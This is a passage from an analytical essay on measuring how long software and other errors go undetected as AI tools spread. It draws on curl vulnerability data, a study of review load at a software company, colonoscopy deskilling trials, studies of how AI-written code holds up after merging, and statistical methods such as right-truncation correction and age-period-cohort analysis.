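Until then, whole batches of curl vulnerabilities are probably the best substitute, because the project publishes all of them, whatever their age. AI tools may not have found every one, but Stenberg attributes the unusually high number in 2026 to these tools.

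The project published eight vulnerabilities on 29 April 2026. Stenberg, posting as bagder (2026), lists four that had been in the code for 20.66, 20.95, 21.91 and 22.75 years. Even if the other four had been brand new, the mean age of the batch would be 10.8 years, well above the all-time average of eight years. This is consistent with a surge, although a batch of eight is small.

The June batch is partly evidence to the contrary. Its 18 vulnerabilities lowered the all-time median age, so more than half of them must have been less than about seven years old. It also included a flaw from March 2001, the oldest in curl so far. This mixture also fits the stock model, in which a new tool finds errors remaining from every past year along with the usual recent ones. Together, the two batches suggest that AI tools are finding more very old flaws in curl without greatly raising the typical age of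 the flaws found.

Records for the oldest curl flaw don't show whether tools have improved, because they would keep rising as curl ages even if the tools stayed the same. In March 2026, bagder announced a flaw that had lasted 24.97 years, a record that stood for about three months. *A twenty-five years old curl bug* had already described one of 9,039 days, or 24.7 years, in December 2024, and the record before that was 8,729 days.

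### When new tools keep arriving

The surge in the first example fades because only one tool arrives. Suppose instead that the 20 hard errors made each year are of four kinds, five of each, and that each kind needs its own tool. The first tool arrives after 20 years and another follows every five years, each finding its own kind at *h* = 0.5:

| Tool | Arrives in year | Mean age just before | Mean age just after |
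|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20 | 1.0 year | 4.5 years |
| Second | 25 | 1.7 years | 6.2 years |
| Third | 30 | 2.0 years | 7.8 years |
| Fourth | 35 | 2.4 years | 9.4 years |

Each surge is larger than the one before because later tools find errors that have been piling up for longer. The low points between surges rise too. A straight line fitted through these fifteen years would show latency climbing steadily, even though the company's checking improved with every tool and never got worse. Alexopoulos and colleagues suggest much the same drawn-out surge for fuzzing.

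Something similar seems to be happening to curl, but faster. In October 2025 its maintainers finished working through 809 possible problems reported by two AI tools, of which about 15% were real. Stenberg (2025), in *Daniel's week, October 17, 2025*, thought that they had mostly done the easy fixes and that returns were diminishing. He was wrong about what would follow, though perhaps right about those two tools at the time. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) reports two to three hundred bug fixes in eight to ten months after scans by three AI tools, including fixes for a dozen or more confirmed vulnerabilities. Mythos Preview then examined the same code and found another vulnerability.

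In June, a security engineer from Trail of Bits spent a week on curl, presumably with OpenAI's models, and reported 22 more issues. Stenberg and his colleagues treated one of them as a confirmed vulnerability. The 18 vulnerabilities in that month's release were a record until the 14 October release, which had 22.

A tool can also find old flaws in code that an earlier version has already searched. AISLE, a company that sells AI tools for finding vulnerabilities, says it discovered five curl vulnerabilities in autumn 2025 and another six in 2026. The flaw from 2001 was in the second group, so the first search probably covered the code containing it but missed it. This is the company's own account, but the curl project published all eleven vulnerabilities.

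There are some signs that the surge may be nearing the point where only trivial errors remain. In November 2026 a scanning service run by Anthropic sent curl's maintainers 45 supposed vulnerabilities in one email. *curl on OSS-Scanner* reports that they confirmed five, all of low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs, many of which no user had ever run into. The higher bar for vulnerabilities partly explains this. But the same service had recently found one of the worst curl flaws in years, so it is too early to conclude that only harmless ones remain.

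A surge that hasn't faded is therefore weak evidence against better tools as the cause. An analyst can still check whether each rise followed the arrival of a tool, or run the same version of one tool on work from every year.

### When tools hide weaker human checking

Better tools can also keep latency down while people get worse at finding errors. Suppose that people find ordinary errors at *h* = 1 and a new tool finds the same kind of error at *h* = 0.5. The two rates add up, and whoever gets to an error first takes it out of the stock. With 80 errors a year, the possibilities are:

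| | Mean age of errors found | Found by people each year | Found by the tool each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 1.0 year | 80 | 0 |
| Tool added, people as good as before | 0.67 years | 53 | 27 |
| Tool added, people half as good | 1.0 year | 40 | 40 |

If people become half as good at finding errors just as the tool arrives, the average detection time stays at one year and nothing in the records looks unusual. The only sign of the decline is that the average didn't fall as it should have. Counting how many errors people and the tool each find doesn't solve the problem, because the tool finds some errors before people do, so the number people find drops from 80 to 53 even if they are as good as ever.

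Tools that work before release hide even more. The curl project uses AI reviewers that comment on proposed changes before anyone merges them, and *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* credits them with helping to keep new bugs out. When such a tool catches an error that a human reviewer would have missed, the error is never released, so it never enters a latency figure. If the human reviewers were slowly worsening, the figures would not show it as long as the tool kept catching what they missed.

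An analyst can now learn almost nothing about unaided checking from outside reports to curl. Stenberg reports in *"ignore the slop"* (2026) that the project received hundreds of vulnerability reports within a few months, all involving AI to some extent. A fall in the age of those flaws would benefit curl's users, but it could happen even if nobody could find a flaw without AI any more.

That would still matter, because people have to judge what the tools report. One of the 45 reports in November described curl's correct behaviour as a flaw, and following its advice would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about. The maintainers understood the code well enough to reject the report. Less capable maintainers might have accepted the change, and the average latency would not have changed until somebody discovered the new flaw, possibly years later.

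## What weaker human checking does to the same figures

Weaker checking can raise average latency, leave it unchanged or lower it. The result depends on whether people get worse at reviewing work before release or at finding errors afterwards, and on which errors the average includes.

### Review before release and discovery after it

Suppose reviewers catch a share *q* of all errors before release, so early that their age is close to zero, and people find the rest at the discovery rate *h*. A share 1 − *q* of the errors escapes, and each escaped error waits 1/*h* years on average. An analyst can therefore report either of two averages:

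- over all errors, (1 − *q*)/*h*
- over escaped errors only, 1/*h*

If *h* = 0.5 and *q* falls from 0.9 to 0.5, the average latency over all errors rises from 0.2 years to 1.0. The average over escaped errors stays at 2.0 years, although five times as many errors escape.

Most published figures cover only errors that got past review. Records of vulnerabilities and retracted papers leave out the mistakes that reviewers caught in a draft, because hardly anyone keeps a dated list of them. A long-run decline in review before release could therefore leave the average detection latency in these records unchanged. The retrospectives that Chan and colleagues propose would do better, because they also cover defects caught during review.

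If *h* falls from 0.5 to 0.25 instead, both averages double. Latency for escaped errors therefore mainly measures how well people find errors after release, and those people are often users or outside researchers rather than the company's own reviewers.

### How erosion can shorten latency

When review weakens, the average over escaped errors doesn't even stay level at first. In figures grouped by discovery year, weaker review adds a burst of new errors, all of them young. Suppose a company makes 100 errors a year, *h* stays at 0.5, and *q* drops overnight from 0.9 to 0.5:

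| Time since *q* fell | Escaped errors found per year | Mean age, escaped errors only | Mean age, all errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 10 | 2.0 years | 0.2 years |
| 1 year | 26 | 1.1 years | 0.4 years |
| 2 years | 35 | 1.2 years | 0.5 years |
| 5 years | 47 | 1.6 years | 0.8 years |
| 10 years | 50 | 1.9 years | 1.0 year |

After a year, a manager who looked only at escaped errors would think people were finding them almost twice as fast. The average latency over all errors correctly rises from the start, but after two years it has risen only about a third as far as it eventually will. The number of escaped errors found each year rises soonest, though growth in output or a better tool would also raise it.

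Weaker review can also change which errors escape. An overloaded reviewer will probably miss some obvious mistakes that a fresher one would catch, and users tend to find obvious mistakes quickly. These quick discoveries lower the average detection latency for as long as review stays weak.

Latency can also fall because people stop finding hard errors altogether. Suppose that each year staff find 80 errors that are one year old and 20 harder ones that are five years old, for a mean latency of 1.8 years. If the only people who can find the harder errors leave and nobody replaces them, the mean drops to 1.0 year. The latency figure has improved by 44%, but the company now leaves 20 more errors a year in its programs. The number of errors found falls from 100 to 80, as it could if staff were making fewer mistakes.

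If staff had only become slower, taking ten years to find the hard errors, the mean would eventually have risen to 2.8 years. A gradual loss of skill could therefore raise the average for a while and then, once people give up on the hard errors, lower it below where it began.

### Reviewers with twice as much work

Reviewers may catch fewer errors because they have too much to read, trust automated output too much, are out of practice, or see errors so rarely that they no longer expect any. The best evidence on workload comes from a company where AI roughly doubled what each programmer produced.

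*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer announced that engineers should use AI to double their output within twelve months, as measured by merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed set of changes to a program, and merging it makes the changes part of the program. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

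Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. The total rose 3.1-fold because the number of developers grew too, but the number of people reviewing grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as much to review. Human review thinned out:

| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
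| Pull requests with a written human comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Each reviewer seems to have had a fixed amount of careful attention to give. If only commented reviews had caught errors and nothing had made up for their smaller share, *q* would have fallen by nearly half. But AI reviewers now covered most of the work, and nobody measured how many errors human or AI reviewers missed.

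Common measures of quality barely moved. He and colleagues call the merge rate "essentially flat", although a footnote gives a fall from 91% to 85%. Even a steady merge rate would be weak evidence of quality, since reviewers who approve everything also keep it high. Reverts, which undo earlier changes, are more informative, and they declined slightly as a share of all pull requests.

Quality may have held up, either because the AI reviewers caught what people no longer looked for or because the reviews that disappeared had never caught much. He et al. argue that if lenient review had let through more defective code, reverts and follow-up fixes would have risen. They also found that in the 7 and 14 days after merging AI-written work, authors were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same repository (the project's store of code).

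The worrying possibility is that more errors escaped without more reverts, because somebody has to notice a defect before anyone can revert it, and fewer people were reading the code. If twice as many errors escape but people notice half as large a share of them in time to undo them, the number of reverts stays flat. Programmers may also have repaired bad changes instead of undoing them, since AI makes repairs easy. Bug-fix pull requests per developer grew an estimated 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests.

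That growth in fixes is hard to interpret because He and colleagues could not tell whether the fixes addressed old defects or new ones that AI had introduced. Some of the growth probably comes from AI fixing old bugs. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, a 2026 survey of public code, found bug-fix keywords in 55.4% of the changes made by Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which is 1.32 times the human share in the same projects.

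The flat trend in reverts is good evidence against a surge in obvious failures, but it tells us little about errors that take months to surface, and therefore little about latency. With *h* = 0.5, people would find only about 2% of escaped errors within 14 days.

Evidence from public projects is mixed on how much review AI-assisted work gets. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that 79.0% of merged pull requests written by people together with AI received no review or comment from anyone else. But *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) finds that pull requests from four of five AI agents drew more comments on average than human ones. Comment counts can overstate human review because they include comments from automated reviewers. At the company He and colleagues studied, automated reviewers wrote about half of all comments.

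### Trust and rare errors

A reviewer with plenty of time may still check too little. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites research by Ji and colleagues in which developers trusted AI output too much, skipped critical review and rated AI-written code as more secure than human-written code despite evidence to the contrary. Weaker checking may be easier to reverse than a loss of skill. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and deferred less to automation.

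Psychologists have found in laboratory searches that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. If code reviewers behave the same way, *q* could fall simply because AI systems make fewer mistakes, and users might still be better off. For example, if errors fall from 100 a year to 10 and *q* drops from 0.9 to 0.7 as a result, the share that reviewers miss triples, but only 3 errors escape each year instead of 10.

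### Colonoscopy after exposure to AI

The best-known evidence on lost practice comes from medicine. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A missed adenoma is like an escaped error because it stays hidden until another examination finds it or it causes symptoms, possibly years later. Some clinics now use AI that marks suspected growths on the screen as the doctor works.

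*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it. All 19 doctors were experienced. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations before (28.4%) and in 145 of 648 after (22.4%). The fall was 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

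If the fall reflects weaker checking, doctors found about a fifth fewer of the patients who had adenomas. If they used to find 80% of such patients, they would now find about 63%, and the share they missed would nearly double, from 20% to 37%. The average time to discovery might not reflect this for years, because it would not include the additional missed growths until someone found them.

*Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the study wasn't randomised, so a seasonal difference, an existing trend or a change in the patients could have produced the fall. Selection is a particular worry, because once AI was available, doctors may have used it for the patients most likely to have adenomas, leaving fewer to find in the unaided examinations. The researchers stressed the limits of an observational study, according to a media release on Scimex. Catherine Menon, a computer scientist at the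 University of Hertfordshire, was also cautious in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, calling this the first study with real-world data that might indicate a loss of skill from AI in colonoscopy.

A Norwegian trial the following year did not find the same effect. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they used AI, while they used it, and after the researchers had taken it away. They counted examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp (a growth that may or may not be an adenoma) of 5 millimetres or more:

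| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after AI than before it. Three of the experienced doctors found polyps less often afterwards, and three found them more often.

Both studies may be right. Pedersen and colleagues note that the Polish doctors were still using AI in other examinations when the researchers measured their unaided performance, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Any loss of skill may therefore be temporary. The experienced Norwegian doctors also found no more polyps with AI than without it, which could mean that they paid little attention to it and so were unlikely to lose skill because of it.

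The Norwegian and Polish results are also statistically compatible. Among the experienced Norwegian doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after AI were 0.93 times the odds before, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The lower end would mean a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. The Polish odds ratio was 0.69, with an interval from 0.53 to 0.89. The studies counted different growths, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but a moderate loss of skill, with an odds ratio of about 0.8, would fit both.

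Pedersen and colleagues also discuss a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which doctors' unaided detection did not decline after AI arrived, though the experience doctors gained over those years could have hidden a loss. On this evidence, a loss of skill during regular AI use is plausible, but a lasting loss looks less likely. None of these studies tested whether the same happens to people who review code.

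### AI-written code after merging

Several studies from 2026 follow AI-written code after programmers merge it and compare it with human code. They mostly find that the AI-written code needs more correction, which is weaker evidence about latency than it may seem.

In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) come closest to comparing latency. They looked for repairs made within 30 days of merging in popular open-source projects, and used human annotators and an AI judge to confirm that each repair fixed the specific change. Of 2,012 merged pull requests from AI agents, 3.68% needed such a fix, compared with 2.34% of 4,063 from humans. Within the same repositories, the odds of needing one were 1.62 times as high for agents as for humans (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39).

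In both groups, about half of the fixes made within 30 days came in the first week. But a 30-day window can't show whether people find errors in AI-written code as quickly as errors in human code. If the discovery rate were 0.5 a year for human errors and 0.25 for AI errors, AI errors would take twice as long to find, yet the median age of errors found within 30 days would be just under 15 days in both groups.

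The higher number of fixes to agents' work may also mean that agents make more errors, that reviewers let more of their errors through, or that people find their errors faster. If the same number of errors escaped review in both groups, but 80% of the agents' errors and 50% of the humans' were found and fixed within 30 days, agents' work would receive about 1.6 times as many fixes in that period, close to the gap that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues observed. The agent that did the original work also made 69.6% of the fixes to agents' work, so some fixes may be a developer and an agent finishing a job they had merged too early.

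Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, followed individual lines of code in 182 repositories from May 2025 to May 2026. Programmers and agents changed or removed AI-written lines at about the same rate as human-written lines (1.11 times, not a significant difference), but corrected them at 1.49 times the rate for human-written lines (interval 1.05 to 2.12). After 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of AI-written lines and 2.7% of human-written ones.

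If people found errors in AI-written code more slowly, the ratio of AI corrections to human corrections would rise as the code aged, because more of the errors would be left for later. Xia and Miller found no clear difference in this ratio between the first 21 days and the rest. But with discovery rates of 0.25 and 0.5, the ratio would rise by only about 28% over a year, which is too little to detect with an interval as wide as theirs.

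Some evidence also suggests that human review matters. AI-written lines changed about 6% faster relative to human-written lines for every additional 10 percentage points of pull requests a project merged without review. The link is only just statistically significant, and it covers all changes, including improvements. Projects that skip review probably differ in other ways too.

Different methods can give different answers about the same code. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, analysed 854,139 lines from 215 repositories in 88 ways, varying choices such as how to track a moved line. Code from agents that work under a developer's supervision, mostly GitHub Copilot, generally lasted longer than human code before anyone changed it. For Devin, an agent that works autonomously, people changed its code sooner than human code in 15 of 22 analyses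 across repositories. When the researchers allowed for the tendency of lines in one repository to change together, that fell to 3 analyses, no more than chance would produce.

Rahman and colleagues also question Xia and Miller's finding on corrections. When they applied the same design to their own data, the result depended on how they identified corrections. Keyword rules agreed poorly with human judgement, while AI classifiers agreed with people about as well as two people agreed with each other. Xia and Miller used rules first and AI for the unclear cases, and their labels closely matched one author's on a sample of 100 changes. Their finding may well be right, but it is less certain than its confidence interval suggests.

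Right truncation is a harder limit, because the oldest lines in Xia and Miller's study were 13 months old when it ended. At a discovery rate of 0.5, people would have found only about 42% of the escaped errors in those lines and a smaller share in newer lines.

Researchers at Georgia Tech traced 6 vulnerabilities published in January 2026 to AI-written code, 15 in February and at least 35 in March, according to InfoSecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*. These counts don't show how long the flaws had gone unnoticed. Because the code is so recent, including these flaws would lower the average age of known vulnerabilities even if reviewers were missing more than before.

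## Telling the causes apart from existing records

Records of past errors are often enough to rule out some causes of a rise in latency, because each cause also changes other figures. The most useful of these figures is early discovery, the share of an introduction cohort's errors that people find within a year.

### What each cause predicts

| Cause | Mean age by discovery year | Early discovery by cohort | Number of finds | Timing |
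|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slower growth of errors | Rises | About unchanged | Grows more slowly or falls | Gradual, once growth slows |
| Longer-lived work | Rises | About unchanged | Rises | Gradual, as old work stays in use |
| Harder work | Rises | Falls overall, but not among errors of equal difficulty | Falls, then partly recovers | Follows the change in the work |
| Wider reporting rule | Steps up or down | May step too, but not under a constant definition | Jumps | On the date of the rule |
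| New tool | Jumps, then fades | Unchanged or higher | Jumps, with the old finds credited to the tool | From the tool's arrival |
| Weaker or overloaded checking | Usually rises in the end, but can fall first | Falls even among errors of equal difficulty | Falls at first if people search less well | Strongest where AI output or reviewer load grew most |

The share of each cohort's errors found within a year can distinguish causes that raise average latency by the same amount. Suppose average latency doubles from two years to four. New errors may have been declining by 22% a year, or the discovery rate *h* may have fallen from 0.5 to 0.25. In the first case people still find 39% of each cohort within a year, but in the second they find only 22%. If the average time in use grows from two years to ten, the share rises only slightly, from 32% to 38%, because companies scrap fewer errors before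 anyone finds them.

The number of errors found is harder to interpret. If *h* halves, people at first find half as many errors a year, but undetected errors accumulate, and after four years the number found is back to about 82% of its old level. Growing output could hide the dip altogether, so an analyst should count errors found per unit of output. Venturini and colleagues, for example, divide retractions by the number of papers published. Publication volume alone accounts for about 60% of the variation in retraction counts between countries.

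To test whether a new tool caused a rise in latency, the analyst can exclude the errors credited to the tool and recalculate the mean latency. This works only if the tool finds errors that people could not, because a tool that finds errors people would otherwise have found also lowers the age of the errors that people do find.

Weaker review before release shows up as fewer early discoveries only in records that include the bugs reviewers caught. Few records do, but the Linux kernel's "Fixes:" tags are a partial exception. Corbet counted 2,784 tagged repairs in version 6.0, and 672 of them fixed bugs introduced during that version's own development, so those bugs never reached a release.

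### The same window for every cohort

Nobody can calculate early discovery exactly, because nobody knows how many errors a cohort contains. A practical substitute is to take the errors that people found within 36 months and ask what share of them they found within the first 12. At a constant discovery rate, that share is

(1 − e^(−*h*)) / (1 − e^(−3*h*))

which gives 51% at *h* = 0.5 and 42% at *h* = 0.25. With a constant rate it can't fall below 33%, the value for errors that are equally likely to turn up in any of the 36 months.

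Every cohort is observed for the same 36 months, so neither growth in errors nor the length of the records affects the result. The kernel data that Qu collected on 6 January 2026 would allow this comparison, because the last bugs introduced in 2022 had just reached 36 months.

The main drawback is delay. An error made in December 2026 doesn't reach 36 months until December 2029, and a company losing control of its AI-written work would want to know sooner. The share also drops by only 9 percentage points, from 51% to 42%, when *h* halves, because people find fewer errors over the whole three years as well as in the first year. An analyst needs about 500 found errors in each cohort to have an 80% chance of detecting that drop.

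A shorter window gives results sooner but is much less sensitive. Of the errors people find within nine months, they find 38% in the first three months at *h* = 0.5 and 35% at *h* = 0.25. An analyst would need about 8,000 errors in each cohort to tell those shares apart.

Longer use can also cause a false alarm, even though it hardly affects early discovery. Suppose again that average time in use grows from two years to ten while *h* stays at 0.5. The 12-in-36 share falls from 67% to 54%, a larger drop than halving *h* causes, because more artifacts now last long enough for people to find errors in the second and third years. Counting only artifacts that stayed in use for the full 36 months avoids this problem, since their share is 51% both before and after the change.

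The share can even improve when people give up on hard errors, because an error that nobody finds within three years drops out of the calculation. An analyst should therefore also check how many errors people found within those three years, relative to the amount of work.

All of this requires a reliable date for each error. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches* (Li and Paxson, 2017) examined more than 3,000 vulnerabilities in 682 open-source projects and found that a third were over three years old when they were fixed. It dated each vulnerability by the most recent change that could have introduced it, which gives a minimum age. A later test on vulnerabilities with known origins found that ages estimated this way were 347 days too low on average.

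This error would distort a trend because it was not constant. In Chromium, the shortfall was about 229 days larger for flaws fixed from 2014 on than for those fixed earlier, so the method would have hidden that much of any rise. Even estimates that are right on average don't help with a 12-month window if individual dates are often wrong by two or three years. The window works for records with exact dates, such as curl's.

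### Methods from AIDS research

Medical researchers had a similar problem in the 1980s, when they studied how long AIDS takes to develop after HIV infection. They could date the infection for patients infected through a blood transfusion, but they learned of these patients only once AIDS had developed. The data therefore lacked recent infections that were slow to progress to AIDS, just as error records lack recent errors that are hard to find.

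Researchers solved part of the problem by counting time backwards from the end of the study, an approach that *On a simple estimation of the proportional odds model under right truncation* credits to Lagakos and colleagues. Applied to errors at the end of 2026, it might start from these numbers:

| Year introduced | Found the same year | Found the next year | Found two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
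| 2024 | 40 | 24 | 16 |
| 2025 | 60 | 36 | Not yet known |
| 2026 | 100 | Not yet known | Not yet known |

A simple count suggests that people find 72% of errors (200 out of 276) in the year they are made. This estimate is too high because most of the errors are too recent for anyone to have found them late.

The backwards method begins with the longest delay, which is two years. Only the 2024 cohort is old enough to include errors found two years later, and these make up 16 of its 80 errors (20%). The other 80% were found sooner. The next step combines the 2024 and 2025 cohorts, in which people found 160 errors in the year they were made or the year after, 100 of them (62.5%) in the year they were made. Multiplying 80% by 62.5% gives 50%, the share of errors found by two years later that were found in the year they were made.

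This calculation does not use the 100 errors from 2026. They could only enter the records if someone found them that same year, so they contain no information about speed, and we cannot use them, by any method, to determine whether people have recently become slower.

Seaman, Presanis and Jackson (2021), in *Estimating a time-to-event distribution from right-truncated data in an epidemic*, review this method and several others. The basic versions assume that the delay doesn't depend on when it began. An analyst studying a trend in latency can't assume that, but can compare cohorts at each step instead. In the example, 24 of 64 errors from 2024 were found in the second year rather than the first, as were 36 of 96 from 2025. Both shares are 37.5%, so there is no sign of a slowdown. If 60 errors from 2025 had been found in the second year, the share would have risen to 50%. Seaman and colleagues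 describe regression methods that make such comparisons for many cohorts at once.

The start of a record can distort the data as well. *Robust inverse probability weighted estimators for doubly truncated Cox regression* uses records of 295 transfusion patients diagnosed with AIDS between 1982, when the disease was discovered, and 1986. Anyone who developed it before 1982 is missing, much as the kernel's records lack repairs from before the "Fixes:" tag. Methods for data cut off at both ends would suit the older kernel cohorts better than a simple average.

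Without further assumptions, none of these methods can show what share of errors takes longer to find than the longest window in the data, or what share nobody will ever find. In the example, the 50% refers only to errors that people find within two years, so it would be the same whether ten or a thousand other errors from 2024 remain undetected.

An analyst can fill the gap by assuming that delays follow a particular curve, but the answer then depends heavily on the curve. Seaman and colleagues show this with 304 people who had died with COVID-19 by 5 April 2020 and whose symptoms had a known starting date. Only 2% had lived for more than 30 days after their symptoms began. Among everyone who would eventually die, the estimated share living that long ranged from 21% to 88%, depending on the curve and the fitting method. The two curves the researchers tried looked much more alike over the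 period the data covered than beyond it.

Assumptions about growth also had a large effect. With one of the curves, the estimated average time from symptoms to death was 19 days when the researchers estimated the epidemic's growth from their data (about 0.11 a day), and 36 days when they took a figure of 0.14 from earlier research. One of the methods they review can't separate growth from speed without such a figure, for the same reason that the mean age of found errors depends on the sum *h* + *g*. An analyst who misjudged how fast AI errors were multiplying could easily misestimate how long they take to find.

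Drug safety monitoring may be a closer parallel than AIDS, because it depends on people choosing to report what they notice. *Estimating time-to-onset of adverse drug reactions from spontaneous reporting databases* applies the same kind of correction to the time between starting a drug and having a bad reaction. But the correction can't make up for the short history of AI-written code.

### Three trends that statistics cannot separate

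Even with complete data on the discovery rate for errors of every age in every cohort, an analyst could not tell from the rates alone whether people were getting worse at checking.

The problem is that the year in which people find an error is the year it was made plus its age. Three things may be changing steadily. Errors may become easier or harder to find as they age, each year's errors may be harder than the last, and people may become better or worse at finding errors of any age. If *a* is an error's age, *c* the year it was made and *p* the year in question, a simple model is

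log *h* = constant + α*a* + β*p* + γ*c*

where α, β and γ are the yearly changes due to age, to people's ability and to the errors themselves. But *p* = *c* + *a*, so the model is the same as

log *h* = constant + (α + β)*a* + (β + γ)*c*

The data determine only the two sums, so adding any amount to both α and γ and subtracting it from β leaves every predicted rate unchanged.

For example, suppose that within each cohort the discovery rate stays constant as errors age, and that each cohort's rate is about 10% lower than the one before. At least three explanations fit these facts equally well:

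| Explanation | Age (α) | People (β) | Errors (γ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People check as well as before, but the work gets harder | 0 | 0 | −10% |
| People get worse, and errors become more noticeable with age | +10% | −10% | 0 |
| People get better, but the work gets much harder | −10% | +10% | −20% |

The first explanation is relative erosion, the second is absolute erosion, and the third is that people are improving. All three are plausible. As a program ages, its errors may become more noticeable because it gains users, or less noticeable because people have already found the easy ones.

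Social scientists know this as the age-period-cohort problem and have tried to get around it for decades. *Thoughts on new statistical procedures for age-period-cohort analyses* (2009) gives an example from American politics. If the whole population became 1% more Democratic every year, each person became 1% more Republican with every year of age, and each cohort was 1% more Republican than the one born a year earlier, the three trends would cancel out and a survey would show no change. The paper agrees with earlier statisticians that the problem has no general solution.

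Some methods produce an answer anyway by fixing part of the result in advance, for instance by setting the effects of two neighbouring ages to zero. *Methodological insights in Bayesian Age-Period-Cohort analysis* (2025), a study of falling fertility in Puerto Rico, points out that such constraints change the estimates and should be based on theory. If an analyst accepts a program's default settings, the programmer's choice of constraint in effect determines whether people appear to be getting worse.

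Only the straight-line parts of the trends are impossible to separate. *Constraints in Random Effects Age-Period-Cohort Models* (2019) notes that statisticians have known since at least 1983 that they can estimate bends and jumps without extra assumptions. *Systematic simulation of age-period-cohort analysis* (2023) derives the same result with the algebra above. If discovery rates suddenly dropped in 2025 for errors of every age, something must have happened in 2025. A steady loss of skill over ten years would cause no such sudden drop, so the gradual erosion that many people fear is the hardest kind to detect this way.

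The model may also be too simple. *The Age-Period-Cohort-Interaction Model for Describing and Investigating Inter-Cohort Deviations* (2019) argues that the deeper mistake is to assume that age, period and cohort have independent effects that add up. This criticism applies to error records, because a new tool may speed up the discovery of ten-year-old errors far more than new ones, so its effect depends on the combination of age and year. A model of three separate trends can't represent this, and would probably attribute some of the effect to cohorts that were already old when the tool was introduced.

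### Outside information that settles the matter

An analyst who knows any one of the three trends from another source can work out the other two. In the example, if errors have not become harder to find (γ = 0), then people must be getting about 10% worse each year. But any mistake about the known trend carries over in full to the other two. If errors were getting 5% harder to find each year, people would be getting only about 5% worse.

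The trend that is easiest to measure is a sensible starting point. For the political example, *Thoughts on new statistical procedures for age-period-cohort analyses* suggests that assuming no overall trend across years may be reasonable, and that assuming people's views don't change with age is less so. For software, numbers of users and hours of use would give some idea of how much more exposure an error gets as it ages. Staffing records can help with the trend in people. In a follow-up to her kernel study, Qu (2026) reports that the most active reviewers fixed about 15% of bugs in 2010 and about 30% in 2020 to 2024. This makes a decline in the kernel's reviewing capacity less likely, though it doesn't show how well those reviewers would do with bugs of a fixed difficulty.

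Of these trends, AI is most likely to change the one in the errors themselves. One way to study it is to run a single version of a tool on work from every year. *2020 State of the Octoverse* (2021), a report from the code-hosting company GitHub, did this with CodeQL, the company's static analysis tool for finding security flaws. GitHub applied the same version and rules to every change in several thousand popular open-source projects over five years. A line of code written in 2020 was just as likely to introduce a potential vulnerability as one written in 2016.

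This is fairly good evidence that the number of such errors per line had not fallen, because no reporting rule or new tool could have affected the comparison. The comparison covers only errors that CodeQL can recognise, and some of CodeQL's alerts are false. Programmers who already used CodeQL would have removed many of the flaws it looks for, which would make later code appear cleaner than it was.

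The same approach could help with latency. Unlike ordinary records, the tool provides a list of errors of constant kinds that includes ones nobody had found. An analyst could check how many of those errors people had repaired within a year without the tool's help. If that share fell from one cohort to the next, people would be getting slower at finding errors of the same kinds. The analyst would have a result after 12 months rather than 36, because there would be no need to wait to see how many errors eventually turn up. However, the test would not cover errors that the tool misses, and those may be more important.

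### Before and after, with a comparison group

A sudden change gives the analyst something to work with, and a comparison group makes it far more useful. Suppose that a company gives AI agents to half of its teams in January 2026 and to none of the others. For each group, the analyst calculates the 12-in-36 share for errors made before and after that date:

| | Errors made before | Errors made after | Change |
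|---|---|---|---|
| Teams with AI agents | 51% | 42% | −9 points |
| Other teams | 51% | 49% | −2 points |

The other teams also became slightly slower, perhaps because of a new reporting rule or because the company lost some users. Whatever the reason, it probably affected the teams with AI agents too. Subtracting the other teams' change from the change in the teams with AI agents leaves a drop of 7 percentage points that needs another explanation.

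This method accounts for the three trends by assuming that, without the AI agents, both groups would have changed by the same amount. The analyst can't prove this, but can check whether the two groups changed by similar amounts in earlier years. If early discovery was already falling faster in the teams that later got AI agents, the comparison is unreliable. Choosing at random which teams get AI agents would largely remove this problem.

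The groups also need to record errors in the same way. In a comment below Corbet's article, the programmer who says he invented the "Fixes:" tag notes that the kernel's networking developers began to require it earlier than others did. Comparing networking with another part of the kernel over those years would therefore show a difference caused by the tagging rule. The comparison will also be skewed if the same people review both groups' work, because a large amount of AI-written code will slow their reviews of everything, and the comparison will understate its effect.

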